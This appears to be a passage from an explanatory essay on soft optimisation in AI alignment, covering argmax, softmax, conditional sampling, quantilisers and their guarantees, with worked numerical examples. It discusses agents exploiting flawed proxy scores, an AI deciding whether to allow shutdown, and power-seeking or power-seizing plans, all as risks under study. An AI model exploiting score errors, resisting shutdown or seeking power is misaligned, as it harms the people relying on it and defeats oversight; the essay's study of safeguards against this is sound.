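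Noise does make a long search less worthwhile. Without any errors, looking at 1,000 options instead of 10 raises the expected value of the option chosen by about 1.7. With $\sigma = 10$, the gain is less than 0.2. If thinking takes a lot of time or computing power, a sensible planner in a very uncertain world will stop early. This supports Turner's picture of agents that consider only a few plans, but an agent with better forecasts or cheaper computing has good reason to search more.

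Softmax can also help an agent learn from what it tries. The essay *we can do better than argmax*, which is about how to divide effort among causes, uses the example of choosing where to eat. A diner using argmax goes every day to the restaurant that currently seems best. A diner using softmax might go there about 70% of the time, to the second best about 20% and to the third about 5%, and so find out whether the first impressions were right. The temperature should fall as the diner learns more. At the temperature that gives 70% and 20%, the diner is 3.5 times as likely to choose the best restaurant as the second best. At a tenth of that temperature, the same difference in quality makes the diner $3.5^{10}$, or about 276,000, times as likely to choose the best.

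Softness of this kind therefore fades as an agent becomes better informed. A designer worried about a flawed score needs softness that remains, because the agent can learn everything about the world and still have the wrong score.

It seemed to Dai that the case against argmax applied equally to softmax, which makes nearly the same choices when the gaps between scores are large. He had in mind an AI deciding whether to let people shut it down. The example of the thousand plans supports his point. Softmax is practically certain to take the corrupt plan at $\beta = 1$, and takes it about 93% of the time even at $\beta = 10$.

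Cannell thought that growing uncertainty makes small flaws in the goal matter less at long range, because agents with different goals will all try to keep a wide range of futures within their control. He considered this good news, but it creates another danger, because agents that seek control regardless of their goals may not leave much of it to people.

### Is sampling the same as maximising with a cost?

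Another of Turner's readers suggested that the brain works a bit like an image generator. In this account, the brain has a model of which plans are plausible, and a separate judgement of whether a plan will work influences which plans the model generates. Maximising the judgement alone would produce nonsense. This started a dispute over whether drawing a plan from such a model is different from searching for the best one.

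Drawing from the model subject to a condition is called conditional sampling. If $A$ is the set of plans that meet the condition, then

$$p(a \mid A) = \begin{cases} p(a)/p(A) & \text{if } a \text{ is in } A,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

One commenter argued that this is basically argmax with an added cost for departing from the model. For distributions he was right. Any distribution $\pi$ that picks only plans in $A$ satisfies

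$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid A)) + \ln \frac{1}{p(A)}.$$

The last term is fixed, and the one before it is zero only if $\pi$ is the conditional distribution. So conditional sampling meets the condition while staying as close to the model as possible. It is a limiting case of the softmax rule, with a score of zero for plans in $A$ and minus infinity for the rest. The quantiliser is an example, where the condition is that the plan is in the top fraction $q$.

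A second commenter offered a counterexample. Suppose someone wants GPT-3, an early large language model, to write an essay of 600 tokens (words or parts of words) praising a company. One method is to sample five essays and keep the one that a sentiment classifier rates as most positive. Another is to score every possible text by its sentiment, with a penalty for texts GPT-3 is unlikely to produce, and keep the highest-scoring one. The commenter expected the first method to give a reasonable essay and the second to repeat "good" for 600 tokens. He hadn't run the second method, which would be infeasible, but the arithmetic supports his prediction.

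Suppose natural prose offers about eight equally likely choices at each token. There are then $8^{600} \approx 10^{542}$ natural 600-token essays, each with a probability of about $10^{-542}$. Suppose also that the model starts repeating "good" in only one essay in a billion, but that each further repetition then has a 99% chance. The fully repetitive essay has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. A sampler would almost never produce it, but it is about $10^{530}$ times as likely as any particular natural essay. A penalty for unlikely texts will therefore favour the repetitive essay, and so will the sentiment classifier if it counts positive words.

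The KL penalty avoids this because it contains a term that the penalty on single texts lacks. Written out,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln p(a)] + H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a).$$

The term $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out the choices are. The entropy is zero for a rule that always gives the same text. The two kinds of penalty have the following effects in the essay example.

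| Rule | Average $\ln p(a)$ | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sample a natural essay at random | −1,248 | 1,248 | about 0 |
| Always write "good good good" | −27 | 0 | 27 |

A penalty on single texts counts only the first column, so it strongly favours the repetitive text. The KL divergence also includes the entropy, so natural sampling scores better.

Charles Foster, who had started the dispute by doubting that the two were the same, settled it with the first commenter in private messages. They agreed that conditional sampling solves a maximisation problem over distributions, but that a single sample doesn't necessarily resemble the plan that a search over individual plans would select.

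That doesn't make conditional sampling safe. Each plan that meets the condition has a probability ratio of $1/p(A)$, which is very large if the condition is rare. In the thousand-plan example, conditioning on a score above 99 leaves only the corrupt plan, so the sampler picks the same plan as argmax. The first commenter thought that a capable enough AI, conditioned on something very unlikely, might have large and reliable effects on the world. Foster expected it mostly to fail or produce nonsense. The answer depends on which plans the model contains, which can't be worked out from the algebra.

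### Which disagreements are about words?

Any behaviour can be described as argmax if the observer is free to choose the scores. As one reader noted, the observer can give a score of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and the agent then counts as a maximiser. But nobody could use those scores to predict what the agent will do next, and none of the arguments about flawed evaluators would apply to them.

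Looking for an argmax in the agent's code doesn't settle the matter either. A standard way to sample from the softmax rule is to add a fresh random number $g_a$ to each plan and take

$$\arg\max_a \left[\frac{s(a)}{\beta} + \ln p(a) + g_a\right],$$

where the random numbers follow a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The program contains an argmax, but its output is an exact softmax sample. In the essay example, each natural text starts about 1,248 points down because it is so unlikely. But there are $10^{542}$ of them, each with its own random number, and the largest of those numbers is typically about 1,248, which makes up the difference.

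Much of Turner's dispute with Byrnes was also about wording. Byrnes had written that human brains more or less choose plans by optimising an internal evaluator, and that he doubted anyone could build a generally capable AI that didn't. He thought Turner was objecting only to simple, fixed evaluators combined with an enormous search. After they talked, Turner attributed the disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the example of the day out with a brother. Under the clarified definition, a brain can evaluate every plan it considers without being a grader-optimiser.

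Shah was still not satisfied, because he could find no clear definition under which Turner's diamond program was safe but the proposals Turner rejected were not. Those proposals included the approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly. Turner thought their remaining disagreement was mostly about how hard each kind of agent would be to build and align, which is a question of fact.

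It is still unknown how often a capable agent will think of plans that fool it, how much it will need to search, and whether training can give it the motives of value-child. Experiments could help answer all three questions, but the participants argued mainly from introspection, thought experiments and analogies with people. Their exchange shows that an agent can be highly capable without comparing every possible plan, but it doesn't settle whether the agents that developers build will search little enough to be safe. A designer who doesn't want to rely on the agents' good sense needs a rule that limits the search from outside. One reader remarked that a preference for plausible plans sounded like a reinvention of quantilisation, and that the designer would still have to find a trustworthy source of plans.

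## What does quantilisation guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

A quantiliser limits the search from outside by choosing at random from a trusted source's plans, making no plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under that source. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very probably safe even though nobody has inspected the apple. Taylor turned this idea into theorems, which Carey restates with proofs.

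### The bound on hidden cost

A plan's hidden cost, $c(a) = s(a) - v(a)$, is the error in its score. This is Carey's $i(a)$ with the sign reversed. Taylor assumed that $c(a)$ is never negative, so the proxy may overrate a plan but never underrates it. Let $k$ be the expected hidden cost of a plan drawn from the base distribution. The designer needs some idea of how large $k$ is, but doesn't need to know which plans have hidden costs.

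The proof starts from the cap, $\pi_q(a) \le p(a)/q$. Since the hidden cost is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up over all plans:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{k}{q}.$$

True value is score minus hidden cost, so the agent's expected true value is at least $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[s] - k/q$.

In the thousand-plan example, the corrupt plan has a hidden cost of 1,100 and every other plan has none, so $k = 1.1$. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ picks at random among the top hundred plans. It picks the corrupt one 1% of the time, so its expected hidden cost is 11. This equals the bound, $k/q$, because all the cost falls on a plan that the quantiliser keeps. If the corrupt plan had scored 1 instead of 100, the quantiliser would have dropped it, and the expected hidden cost would have been zero.

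The same proof also bounds the probability of any kind of disaster. If the trusted source causes a disaster once in a million choices, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ causes one at most once in 100,000.

The bound only limits harm relative to the source; it doesn't ensure that the agent does well. With $q = 0.1$, the expected score in the example is 10.4, so the expected true value is −0.6, compared with 4.0 for choosing at random. With $q = 0.5$, the expected true value is about 5.5, so the benefit depends on a good choice of $q$. Taylor later added the option of doing nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0, a designer should leave the quantiliser switched off at $q = 0.1$ but run it at $q = 0.5$.

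An agent can't get around the cap by listing a dangerous plan in many slightly different versions. The trusted source sets the probabilities, so the versions share whatever probability it gives to plans of that kind. Listing more versions would work only if the agent drew up its own list and treated every entry as equally likely.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Imagine an adversary who knows the agent's rule and can put the hidden cost on any plans they like, as long as the expected cost under the base distribution stays at $k$. The adversary's best move is to find the plan with the largest probability ratio, $a^\dagger$, and put all the cost there. That plan then costs $k/p(a^\dagger)$, and the agent's expected cost is

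$$\pi(a^\dagger)\,\frac{k}{p(a^\dagger)} = k \max_a \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}.$$

So the worst case depends only on the largest probability ratio. For argmax over the thousand plans, that ratio is 1,000, which gives a worst case of 1,100.

An agent has no guarantee if it might pick a plan that the base distribution never produces, because the adversary can make that plan as harmful as they like without raising $k$. When plans vary continuously, as the angles of a robot's joints do, each exact plan has a base probability of zero, so an agent that settles on a single plan has no guarantee. Carey points out that this rules out any method that picks the one action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to the demonstrations.

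If the designer accepts a largest ratio of $1/q$, the quantiliser gives the highest expected score within that limit. Suppose another rule respects the limit but leaves a high-scoring plan below its limit while a lower-scoring plan has some probability. Moving probability from the lower plan to the higher one, up to its limit, raises the expected score and keeps the worst-case cost within $k/q$. When no such move is left, the top plans are all at their limits and the rest have no probability, which is the quantiliser's distribution.

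The adversary represents complete ignorance about where the costs lie, so a designer who knows more can do better. Several people have asked why a quantiliser doesn't also discard the top of the ranking, since the worst errors seem likely to be there. In the example, a rule that discarded the top-scoring plan and picked among the next hundred would get about 9.5. But if the corrupt plan had scored 9.95 instead of 100, the same rule would have discarded a good plan and kept the corrupt one. Against an adversary who can put the cost anywhere, discarding the top lowers the score with no benefit.

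### Ranks and scores

A quantiliser uses only the order of the scores, so raising the corrupt plan's score from 100 to a million would not change how often the quantiliser picks it. The softmax rule uses the size of the scores, which makes a large difference even when the rule is very soft.

| Rule, applied to the thousand plans | Chance of the corrupt plan | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
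|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 0.1% | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Quantiliser, $q = 0.5$ | 0.2% | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Quantiliser, $q = 0.1$ | 1% | 11 | −0.6 |
| Best-of-10 | 1% | 11 | −1.0 |
| Softmax, $\beta = 100$ | 0.26% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Softmax, $\beta = 10$ | 93% | 1,020 | −927 |
| Argmax | 100% | 1,100 | −1,000 |

At $\beta = 100$, the softmax rule makes the best ordinary plan only 1.1 times as likely as the worst, so it gains almost nothing from the 999 accurate scores. It still makes the corrupt plan 2.6 times as likely as random choice does, and it performs worse overall. A quantiliser with $q \approx 0.39$ picks the corrupt plan just as often, but its expected true value is 5.5.

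A limit on KL divergence doesn't fix this, because a very large probability ratio on a rarely chosen plan adds little to the divergence. Consider a rule that takes the corrupt plan 5% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the ordinary plans. It is only 0.15 nats from the base distribution, while the quantiliser with $q = 0.5$ is 0.69 nats away. Yet the rule's expected hidden cost is 55, compared with 2.2 for the quantiliser.

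Capping the scores helps, because if every score lies between 0 and $S$, no probability ratio under the softmax rule can exceed $e^{S/\beta}$. Capping the scores in the example at 10 would limit the ratio to 2.7 at $\beta = 10$. But the designer would need to know roughly how high a genuine score can go.

The same weakness affects a proposed variant of the quantiliser that keeps every plan scoring within some margin of the highest, such as 10%. Of the thousand plans, it would keep only the corrupt one, because no other plan scores at least 90. The variant is more promising when the score has a known maximum and people are confident that some safe plan comes close to it. This might be true for an agent that needs to make one paper clip and has steel and simple tools.

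Best-of-$n$ can raise a plan's probability by at most a factor of $n$, however large the scores are, because a plan must be among the $n$ draws to be chosen, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap as a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$. It does slightly worse in the table because, about 35% of the time, none of its ten draws is in the top tenth.

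An agent can also approximate a quantiliser more closely by drawing $N$ plans and picking at random from the best $qN$ of them. The cap still holds exactly. Plan $a$ accounts for $Np(a)$ of the draws on average, and each draw has at most a $1/(qN)$ chance of selection, so the plan's overall probability is at most

$$N p(a) \times \frac{1}{qN} = \frac{p(a)}{q}.$$

Best-of-$n$ is the case where $N = n$ and the agent keeps a single draw. Sampling is practical when $q$ is moderate, but a quantiliser with a $q$ of one in a million needs at least a million draws for each decision.

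The cap also limits how often a quantiliser can succeed at hard tasks. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn considers quantilising a generative model, such as a language model. An agent that draws only one sample acts as a good human would. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. If people would find a solution once in a million attempts, best-of-100 sampling will find it at most once in 10,000. Jermyn suggests prompting the model to write as an extremely capable person. This improves the base distribution, but the designer then has to trust the new one.

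### When the proxy can also underrate plans

Taylor's bound assumes that the hidden reward, $i(a)$, is never positive. Carey allows it to be positive as well and asks which rule then has the best guarantee.

He keeps a condition on the demonstrations. The hidden reward of plans drawn from the base distribution must average at least $-k$. This lets a teacher leave something out of the score if her own behaviour shows it. For example, human traders may never write down that they want to avoid a market crash, but they rarely cause one. Without some condition like this, no rule could guarantee anything.

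Suppose first that the hidden reward can be positive, but never more than $B$. The guarantee becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[v] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[s] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,B.$$

The last term is needed because hidden benefits in some plans can offset hidden costs in others when they are averaged. With $k = 1.1$, $q = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, 90% of the source's plans could be one point better than they look and the other 10% could be 20 points worse. The average plan is then 1.1 points worse than it looks, which the condition allows. If the bad tenth is also the top-scoring tenth, the quantiliser always picks from it and loses 20 points, more than the 11 that Taylor's original bound would allow. Quantilising is still the best rule in this case.

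That changes if the hidden reward has a floor of $-C$ but no upper limit. An adversary can then put an enormous hidden benefit on a plan that the quantiliser drops and charge the full cost $C$ on every plan it keeps. The source's average still looks fine. Since the agent may have to pay $C$ whatever it picks, it might as well take the highest score, which guarantees

$$\max_a s(a) - C.$$

Imitating the source exactly instead guarantees $\mathbb{E}_p[s] - k$. Carey proves that no rule can guarantee more than the better of these two. For the thousand plans, $C$ must be at least 1,100, so argmax guarantees at most −1,000, while imitation guarantees 4.0.

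If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other rule makes some plans more likely than they are under the base distribution and others less likely. Suppose two of the thousand plans have hidden rewards of minus one million and plus one million, which cancel out under the base distribution. A quantiliser with $q = 0.5$ that keeps the harmful plan and drops the beneficial one loses 2,000 points on average from this pair, and with larger rewards it could lose any amount.

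It is hard to tell which case applies to a real task. MIRI reports that Taylor herself found that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. An AI running a large organisation for years would probably face such actions, since even routine decisions could have vast effects that nobody can trace. The assumption of an upper limit is more believable for a narrow task, such as designing a machine part, where doing somewhat better than a human is enough and a human designer would rarely do an enormous amount of good without anyone noticing. Quantilising can also help without a guarantee, as it did in some of Carey's experiments.

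### Twenty choices in a row

Taylor's bound covers a single choice. If an agent quantilises separately at each step of a longer task, the ratios multiply. With $q = 0.5$ at each of 20 steps, a sequence of actions can become

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

Suppose that a trader decides each day whether to enlarge or shrink a holding, and that human traders choose each option half the time. The market will crash if and only if the trader enlarges the holding 20 days in a row. Humans would cause a crash in about one in a million 20-day periods. If enlarging always has the higher proxy score, an agent that quantilises daily with $q = 0.5$ will enlarge the holding every day and is certain to cause the crash, even though humans make the same trade on half of all days.

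Taylor studied a case in which the steps are independent and their costs add up. Each step's expected cost then at most doubles, so the total expected cost at most doubles too. The multiplied ratio matters when the harm comes from a combination of steps.

A designer could make each step milder by raising $q$, but to keep the ratio for the whole sequence at 2, $q$ would have to be about 0.966 at each of the 20 steps. The agent could then discard only the worst 3.4% of its options each time.

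The simplest repair is to quantilise whole policies. The agent draws complete 20-step courses of action from the source, ranks them by total score and picks from the top fraction. This restores the cap of $1/q$ but gives up much of the improvement in score. Suppose the score at each step is spread evenly between 0 and 10, independently of the others. Random choice averages 100 points in total. Choosing from the better half at every step averages 150, but choosing from the better half of complete policies averages only about 110, because good and bad steps mostly cancel out within each policy. A quantiliser over whole policies would have to accept the same ratio of a million to be as selective as the step-by-step agent.

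In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, proposed a less costly repair for agents in a Markov decision process. This is a standard model in which the world is always in one of a set of states, and the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each state $x$ has a visible reward $R(x)$ and a hidden penalty that is never negative. Let $z_\pi(x)$ be the share of its time that the agent spends in state $x$ when it follows the policy $\pi$, with later times counting for less. Let $\sigma$ be the trusted source's policy, and $k$ its average hidden penalty. Kosoy's agent chooses the policy that maximises

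$$\mathbb{E}_{z_\pi}[R] - k \max_x \frac{z_\pi(x)}{z_\sigma(x)}.$$

The second term is again the adversary's best move, which now penalises the state that the agent visits too often compared with the source. Kosoy calls the resulting policy quantilal.

In the trading example, the state would include the size of the holding. Humans hardly ever reach a holding 20 steps above its starting size within 20 days, so a policy that led there would have a huge ratio, and the agent would avoid it. If the task were instead a series of unrelated decisions that kept returning to the same few states, the agent could choose from the better half every time with a ratio of about 2. Kosoy's rule therefore distinguishes steps that build towards something unusual from steps that don't, which neither of the simpler methods can do.

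Kosoy also showed that a computer can approximate the quantilal policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Her follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, extends this result to the exact policy. In that sense, quantilising isn't much harder than ordinary optimisation.

The method assumes that the agent knows the states and how its actions change them, and that the penalty depends only on the current state. If the harm depends on the agent's path, the state has to record that path. Recording 20 two-way choices takes about a million states for the last step alone. The method would then limit the ratio for whole histories, much as quantilising whole policies does.

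Tom Everitt and colleagues had already studied quantilisation over many steps in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). According to Carey, their analysis covers ergodic problems, in which the agent can always get back to a state it has left. The analysis therefore doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, which a designer would most want to rule out. Their quantilising agent also needs its designer to set a threshold, and they left open whether the agent could adjust it while learning.

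### Is a quantiliser just a maximiser with less to say?

In 2021 a critic argued that quantilising adds nothing to an older idea. The critic claimed that, for any number $n$, a quantiliser with $q = 2^{-n}$ scores about as well as a maximiser whose strategy must fit into $n$ bits. Researchers had already considered making an AI safe by restricting its inputs and outputs and found this unsatisfactory, so the critic judged quantilisers a failure too.

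In one half of the argument, the maximiser gets a long list of plans drawn from the base distribution by a fixed pseudo-random procedure. A plan in the top fraction $q$ should turn up within roughly the first $1/q$ entries, and writing down its position takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. A maximiser that can choose any of those entries will therefore do at least as well as a typical choice by the quantiliser.

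In the other half, the critic starts with the best strategy that fits into $n$ bits. If that strategy makes up at least $2^{-n}$ or so of the base distribution, a quantiliser with $q$ near $2^{-n}$ will choose it or something that scores as well. That condition holds if the base distribution consists of random computer programs, because short programs are then fairly common, but it needn't hold if the distribution consists of plans that people would make. Ten bits might be enough to specify a program that no human would ever run, and a quantiliser based on human plans would never run it.

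So the full equivalence holds only for a base distribution that nobody should trust. The first half holds for any base distribution, but there the maximiser chooses from a list of plans drawn from that distribution. This is best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ near $1/q$, and it has nearly the same cap on expected harm as the quantiliser, provided that the agent draws a fresh list for each decision. If the list were fixed in advance, the agent would always take the same plan, and an adversary could assign all the harm to that plan.

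The critic also compared only scores and allowed for a constant number of extra bits. A few extra bits usually make little difference to a score, but each one doubles the permitted harm, so ten multiply it by about a thousand.

The objection is still correct that little selection is needed when the source itself is dangerous. If one in a thousand of the source's plans is a workable plan to seize power, and such plans score highest, ten bits of selection are enough to find one.

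### Where would the base distribution come from?

In MIRI's example, an AI asked to cure cancer might reduce cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common, so that people die of that first. A quantiliser will probably avoid this plan if the base distribution gives it a very low probability, but the protection weakens as that probability rises.

The obvious source for the base distribution is an imitation of human planning, but it is not clear what an accurate imitation would look like. One forum reader asked whether a very good model of a person would predict one particular action with near certainty. If it gave that plan a probability of 99%, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ would choose it at least 90% of the time, and would be little better than a copy of her. Another participant answered that people could have made many other plans, and often missed them only because of what they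 happened to think about. The model could vary the starting point of the person's thinking and collect the plans that follow. This would widen the distribution, but it would also include some plans that she would have rejected on reflection.

Errors in the imitation also weaken the guarantee. If $\hat p$ is the imitator's distribution and $p$ is the real person's, then

$$\frac{\pi_q(a)}{p(a)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \times \frac{\hat p(a)}{p(a)}.$$

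Suppose a person would choose some disastrous plan once in a billion times, while the imitator produces it once in a million. Testing would almost never reveal an error that small. At $q = 0.01$, the agent could choose the plan once in 10,000 times, or 100,000 times as often as the person would. This is a practical worry with language models, because they have learned about human behaviour partly from fiction, in which people and machines do many things that real people don't.

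Even with a perfect imitator, someone has to estimate $k$, which is hard when disasters are rare. If 3,000 plans sampled from the source are all harmless, the designer can be 95% confident only that fewer than one in a thousand of the source's plans are disastrous. With $q = 0.01$, that evidence is consistent with the quantiliser choosing a disastrous plan almost one time in ten.

There is no agreed way to build such an agent. An early reader of Taylor's work pointed out that designers can't train one in the normal way, because they can't observe the hidden cost. They suggested protecting the agent only against costs that a machine-learning system could learn to predict, and training the agent and that system against each other. More recently, a writer for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought described training a quantiliser as an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization*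 page calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems fair for the version with a full guarantee, but best-of-$n$ sampling is easy to run.

*Embedded Agency* warns that if the designer of such an agent doesn't know $k$, making the agent more selective will appear to improve its performance, possibly right up to a sudden failure. In the thousand-plan example, lowering $q$ from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the expected score from 7.7 to 19, while the expected true value falls from 5.5 to −91. In nine out of ten runs at $q = 0.01$, the agent picks an excellent ordinary plan and the designer sees nothing wrong.

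## How soft should an optimiser be, and what does softness cost?

A designer using a quantiliser has to choose $q$. In the thousand-plan example, the best value is about 0.45, and both softer and harder settings do worse.

| Setting | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---:|---:|
| $q = 1$ (imitation) | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| $q = 0.45$ | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| $q = 0.1$ | 10.4 | −0.6 |
| $q = 0.01$ | 19 | −91 |
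| Argmax | 100 | −1,000 |

The expected true value in the last column is close to

$$10 - 5q - \frac{1.01}{q}.$$

The best ordinary plan is worth 10. The term $5q$ is the value lost to softness, because a larger $q$ lets in more mediocre plans. The last term is the loss from the corrupt plan, which the agent picks more often as $q$ shrinks. At the best setting, each loss is about 2.25 points. Any $q$ between about 0.2 and 1 beats imitation.

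Choosing from the top 45% of plans takes little more than one bit of optimisation, while argmax takes about ten. If the base distribution is made up of people's own plans, an agent that chooses this way does only a little better than a typical person. That is a lot of performance to give up for protection against one bad plan in a thousand.

### Why the proxy can't set the dial

The expected score rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't show which $q$ is best. That depends on how bad the corrupt plan is, and the scores would be the same however bad it was. If the corrupt plan were worth −100, the best $q$ would be about 0.15. If it were worth −10,000, every setting would do worse than leaving the agent switched off.

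A bad plan need not have a suspiciously high reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Two have a probability of 49% each, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4. A flawed reward gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores slightly higher than the best, even though the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88 under the base distribution. A quantiliser that keeps the top 51% of the distribution by reward gets an average acceptability of 0.88. One that keeps the top 2% gets 0.40, although its average reward is only 0.02 higher.

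The size of the errors also matters. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, simulated an agent that shops for a household but has only rough estimates of how much the household values each good. The simulation ranked 1,000 ways of dividing the budget from lowest to highest estimated value. With moderate errors, a higher rank meant a better average result all the way to the top, so argmax was the best rule. With much larger errors, the average result improved up to about rank 950 and then fell sharply, so taking the plan at the 95th percentile beat taking the top one.

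In a second simulation, the agent had to infer a person's preferences from a ranking of 20 examples. The option it rated highest among 1,000 new ones was one of the worst 200 in about a quarter of the runs. An option picked at random would be that bad only a fifth of the time.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), a method for tuning language models, removes the softmax rule's sensitivity to the size of the scores by replacing each score with its rank among the reference model's answers, scaled from 0 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal policy makes only the top 23% of answers more likely than before, at 0.01 the top 5%, and at 0.001 the top 1%. With ranks as scores, the softmax formula caps the probability ratio at about $1/\beta$ when $\beta$ is small, so the temperature works much like $q$. In the thousand-plan example, softmax over ranks at $\beta = 0.1$ would take the corrupt plan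 about 1% of the time. Using ranks makes $\beta$ easier to interpret, but the designer still has to choose its value.

### Setting the dial from a bound on the error

In 2023 the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen proposed calculating the right amount of optimisation from evidence about how reliable the proxy is. His agent has a distribution $\phi$ over possible utility functions, which gives each plan a range of possible values between 0 and 1 instead of a single score. The range can be wider for strange plans than for familiar ones. Developers might train $\phi$ on human-rated examples of people doing a task well and badly.

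The next ingredient is a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases of the same kind as its training data. Write $\phi(x \mid a)$ for the probability density that the agent's beliefs give to plan $a$ having the value $x$. Gillen assumes that for plans drawn from the base distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[-\ln \phi(v(a) \mid a)\big] \le B.$$

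The quantity in brackets is small when the beliefs gave the true value a high density, and large when they gave it a very low one. So the bound means that the agent's beliefs are good on average for ordinary plans, but it doesn't directly limit how wrong they are about the plans that a search would favour.

The cap on the probability ratio connects the two. Let $1/q$ be the largest ratio that a rule $\pi$ gives to any plan. By the same argument that proves Taylor's bound on hidden cost,

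$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[-\ln \phi(v(a) \mid a)\big] + C \;\le\; \frac{B + C}{q}.$$

The constant $C$ is large enough to keep the error from going below zero, which the proof requires. A rule that doubles the chance of some plans may produce up to twice the error.

Many utility functions will satisfy this looser bound. Call the set of them $G(\pi)$. Gillen's agent assumes the worst one in the set and chooses the rule that does best against it:

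$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{u \in G(\pi)} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[u(a)].$$

A more selective rule picks plans that look better, but it also enlarges the set $G(\pi)$ and makes the worst case in that set worse. The best rule balances these effects. Better evidence about values lowers $B$, so the agent can optimise harder.

Gillen says that if the designer knows only a limit $k$ on the proxy's average absolute error, the best rule is always a quantiliser. For the thousand plans, $k$ is 1.1, and the guaranteed value is highest at $q \approx 0.45$, which is also the true optimum. The two match because the worst case actually occurs in this example.

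With the full distribution $\phi$, the best rule can differ from a quantiliser. In some of Gillen's toy examples, it also discards the plans with the highest estimates, because the beliefs about them are too uncertain. This can help because Gillen's agent, unlike Taylor's, knows something about where the errors are likely to be.

Gillen claimed that soft optimisation makes the value target bigger, meaning that more descriptions of human values would be good enough to use. A hard maximiser needs a description that is right about every plan it might find, whereas a soft optimiser needs one that is right about ordinary plans and suitably unsure about the rest. He thinks the soft optimiser's description is much easier to learn because uncertainty can follow a simple rule, such as being less sure of situations further from the training data. A developer could then ask an agent to run an experiment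 or solve a maths problem without first writing down everything people care about. Gillen hoped for an assistant that could help with alignment research.

The weak point is the bound on $k$. A designer can estimate the average error by testing the beliefs on plans kept out of training. But a sample of 1,000 plans misses the corrupt one about 37% of the time, and the designer then measures zero error, which would suggest using argmax. To allow for unlucky samples, the designer has to assume some limit on how large an error can be, and the resulting bound may be far too cautious. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits, when the true rate is about 1.8%. If the bound on $k$ were nine times too high in the thousand-plan example, the designer would calculate that it was best not to optimise at all.

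### Temptation and other objections

One reader objected that Gillen had limited the damage from Goodhart's law without removing it. Gillen agreed that his agent would still slightly favour plans with overestimated values. At $q = 0.45$, for instance, the quantiliser picks the corrupt plan slightly more than twice as often as the base distribution does. Gillen expected the damage to stay roughly constant as the proxy improves, because the agent would optimise harder only when the evidence justified it.

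The same reader thought that operators would always be tempted to let the agent optimise a little more. The thousand plans show why the temptation is hard to resist. Lowering $q$ from 0.45 to 0.4 raises the expected score by about 0.3 and lowers true value by only 0.03. True value falls by about 1.5 points when $q$ is halved to 0.2, by another 4.5 at 0.1, and by nearly 10 more at 0.05. Even at $q = 0.05$, the corrupt plan turns up only once in 50 runs, so no step looks like a mistake at the time. Dai expected agents that give up argmax to lose to those that don't, which would give operators with competitors another reason to keep lowering $q$.

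Gillen replied that people might interfere less with a calculated value of $q$ than with one chosen by hand. That would help with casual adjustments, but the calculation also has inputs, and an operator who wanted more from the agent could argue for a more optimistic bound.

Another reader raised the familiar problem of long plans, in which each action is likely but the whole sequence is not. Gillen's answer was to start from the distribution over complete plans and draw the actions one at a time, each conditional on the ones before. For a quantiliser over complete plans, the first action should have the probability

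$$\pi_q(a_1) = p(a_1)\,\frac{P(\text{top fraction } q \mid a_1)}{q},$$

where the numerator is the chance that a plan beginning with $a_1$ ends up in the top fraction. If the agent can calculate this at every step, the cap of $1/q$ holds for the whole plan. The reader doubted that agents could often do so exactly. Small errors add up quickly here. If an agent overestimates each step's chance by 10%, a 20-step plan can become $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ times as likely as the cap allows.

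Another comment was that almost any way of restraining an optimiser, including the KL penalty, is the best response to some worst case, so the important question is which worst case describes the real danger. Gillen accepted this and thought the advantage of his approach was that developers could measure its bound rather than guess it.

### When is softness better than good beliefs?

An agent that modelled its own errors correctly could rely on Bayes' rule and would have no reason to be soft. In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, asked what an agent must be missing for softness to help.

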